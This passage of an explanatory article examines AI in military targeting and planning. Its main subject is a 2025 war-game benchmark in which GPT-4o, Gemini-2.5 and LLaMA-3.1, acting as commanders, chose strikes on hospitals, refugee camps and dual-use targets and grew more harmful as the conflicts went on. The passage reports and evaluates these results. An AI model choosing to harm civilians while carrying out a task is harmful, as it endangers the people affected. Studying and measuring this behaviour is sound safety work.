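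The senators also asked whether the military had kept other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting from the public. That question matters most for measuring safety, because no one can estimate how often failures happen from a handful of known ones. A wide enough inquiry could also find friendly-fire cases, though neither of the two incidents in the letter was one. IANS cautions that the material the senators released does not independently establish that either failure happened.

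The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

### Language models as commanders

Minab was a failure to identify a target correctly. Researchers can use simulations to study how much harm a model will choose when it does know what each target is. In October 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

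Each simulation put six unnamed countries into an air conflict, with one model making the decisions for all of them. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, setting the same crisis in either the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The benchmark counts strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. It also gives each target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a residential city as 221.

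| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected civilian casualties per scored strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected civilian casualties per scored strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

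The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the number varied little by region. All three models chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on, so a short test before deployment could miss the worst behaviour. Drinkall concludes that an armed force choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

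Civilian strikes were still a small share of the models' actions. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in at most about 1.4 per cent of its actions, if it used all 252 available (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns). But a single attack on a hospital full of patients is serious, and the models chose these targets from labels that clearly identified them.

The strikes on dual-use targets are closer to the losses a targeting formula accepts, since a commander might lawfully attack a bridge while expecting some civilians to die. The benchmark cannot show whether such an attack would be proportionate, because it assigns no military advantage to the strike. It also treats strikes on military targets as harmless to civilians, so striking an air base in the middle of a city adds nothing to the score.

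Drinkall acknowledges other limits. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The casualty values do not account for warnings, the time of day or how many people are nearby. No officers played the same scenario, so the results cannot show whether the models were more or less careful than people. Such a comparison is feasible, since Max Lamparth and colleagues compared human experts with language models in a different war game in 2024.

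The models were also general-purpose versions that no military supplier had adapted. OpenAI, Google and Meta have since released newer models, which Drinkall's results don't cover. The rates in the table therefore don't show what a current model would do, although anyone with access to one could repeat the test.

### Battle plans and friendly losses

Drinkall's benchmark has no score for friendly casualties. It therefore leaves out a large part of what planning software does, because a battle plan determines where a force's own troops and aircraft will be in danger. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, awarded to Scale AI and partners in March 2025, uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games.

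The US Air Force held several trials of AI-generated battle plans in 2025. In one, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude said that September that some of the software's plans were not fully viable. The Air Force later reported that in another trial, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners' plans. The trials are good evidence that planning software can outperform people at producing workable plans quickly, but they are not evidence about friendly losses, because a workable plan can still send more aircraft into danger than another plan that would achieve the same result.

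At least one experiment counted friendly losses. Two US Army researchers built COA-GPT, an earlier planner that Drinkall cites, and tested it in a military scenario based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The game's score added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost, which is a fairly low casualty weight. A plan that lost five friendly units to destroy six enemy ones gained 10 points, so it would beat an otherwise equal plan that avoided the fight. The researchers had no reason to defend that ratio in a game, but anyone who adapted the method for real operations would need to.

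Records from real wars are even less informative about friendly fire than about civilian deaths, because shootdowns of friendly aircraft are rare. The Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two in 41,000 flights. If better software halved that rate, another 41,000 flights would result in one shootdown on average, but there would still be about a one-in-four chance of two or more. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American jets in March 2026, but that incident isn't evidence either way while the part automation played is unknown.

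Even the total number of American dead in the Iran war is in dispute. In July 2026, according to Garcia and Subramanyam (2026), two members of Congress, the Pentagon's casualty database listed 18 deaths, then dropped four soldiers from the count the next day. They accuse the Pentagon of a cover-up, while the Pentagon blamed a "temporary data disruption". Their account does not concern friendly fire, but researchers cannot calculate what share of deaths friendly fire caused without a reliable total.

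A military can test whether its software protects its own side without waiting for more deaths. It could run the software during exercises with the weapons disconnected and count how often the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. Even a few false labels would reveal a serious fault. To assess accepted losses, officers could give the software and a team of human planners the same past missions and compare the friendly casualties each plan would have risked for the same military gain.
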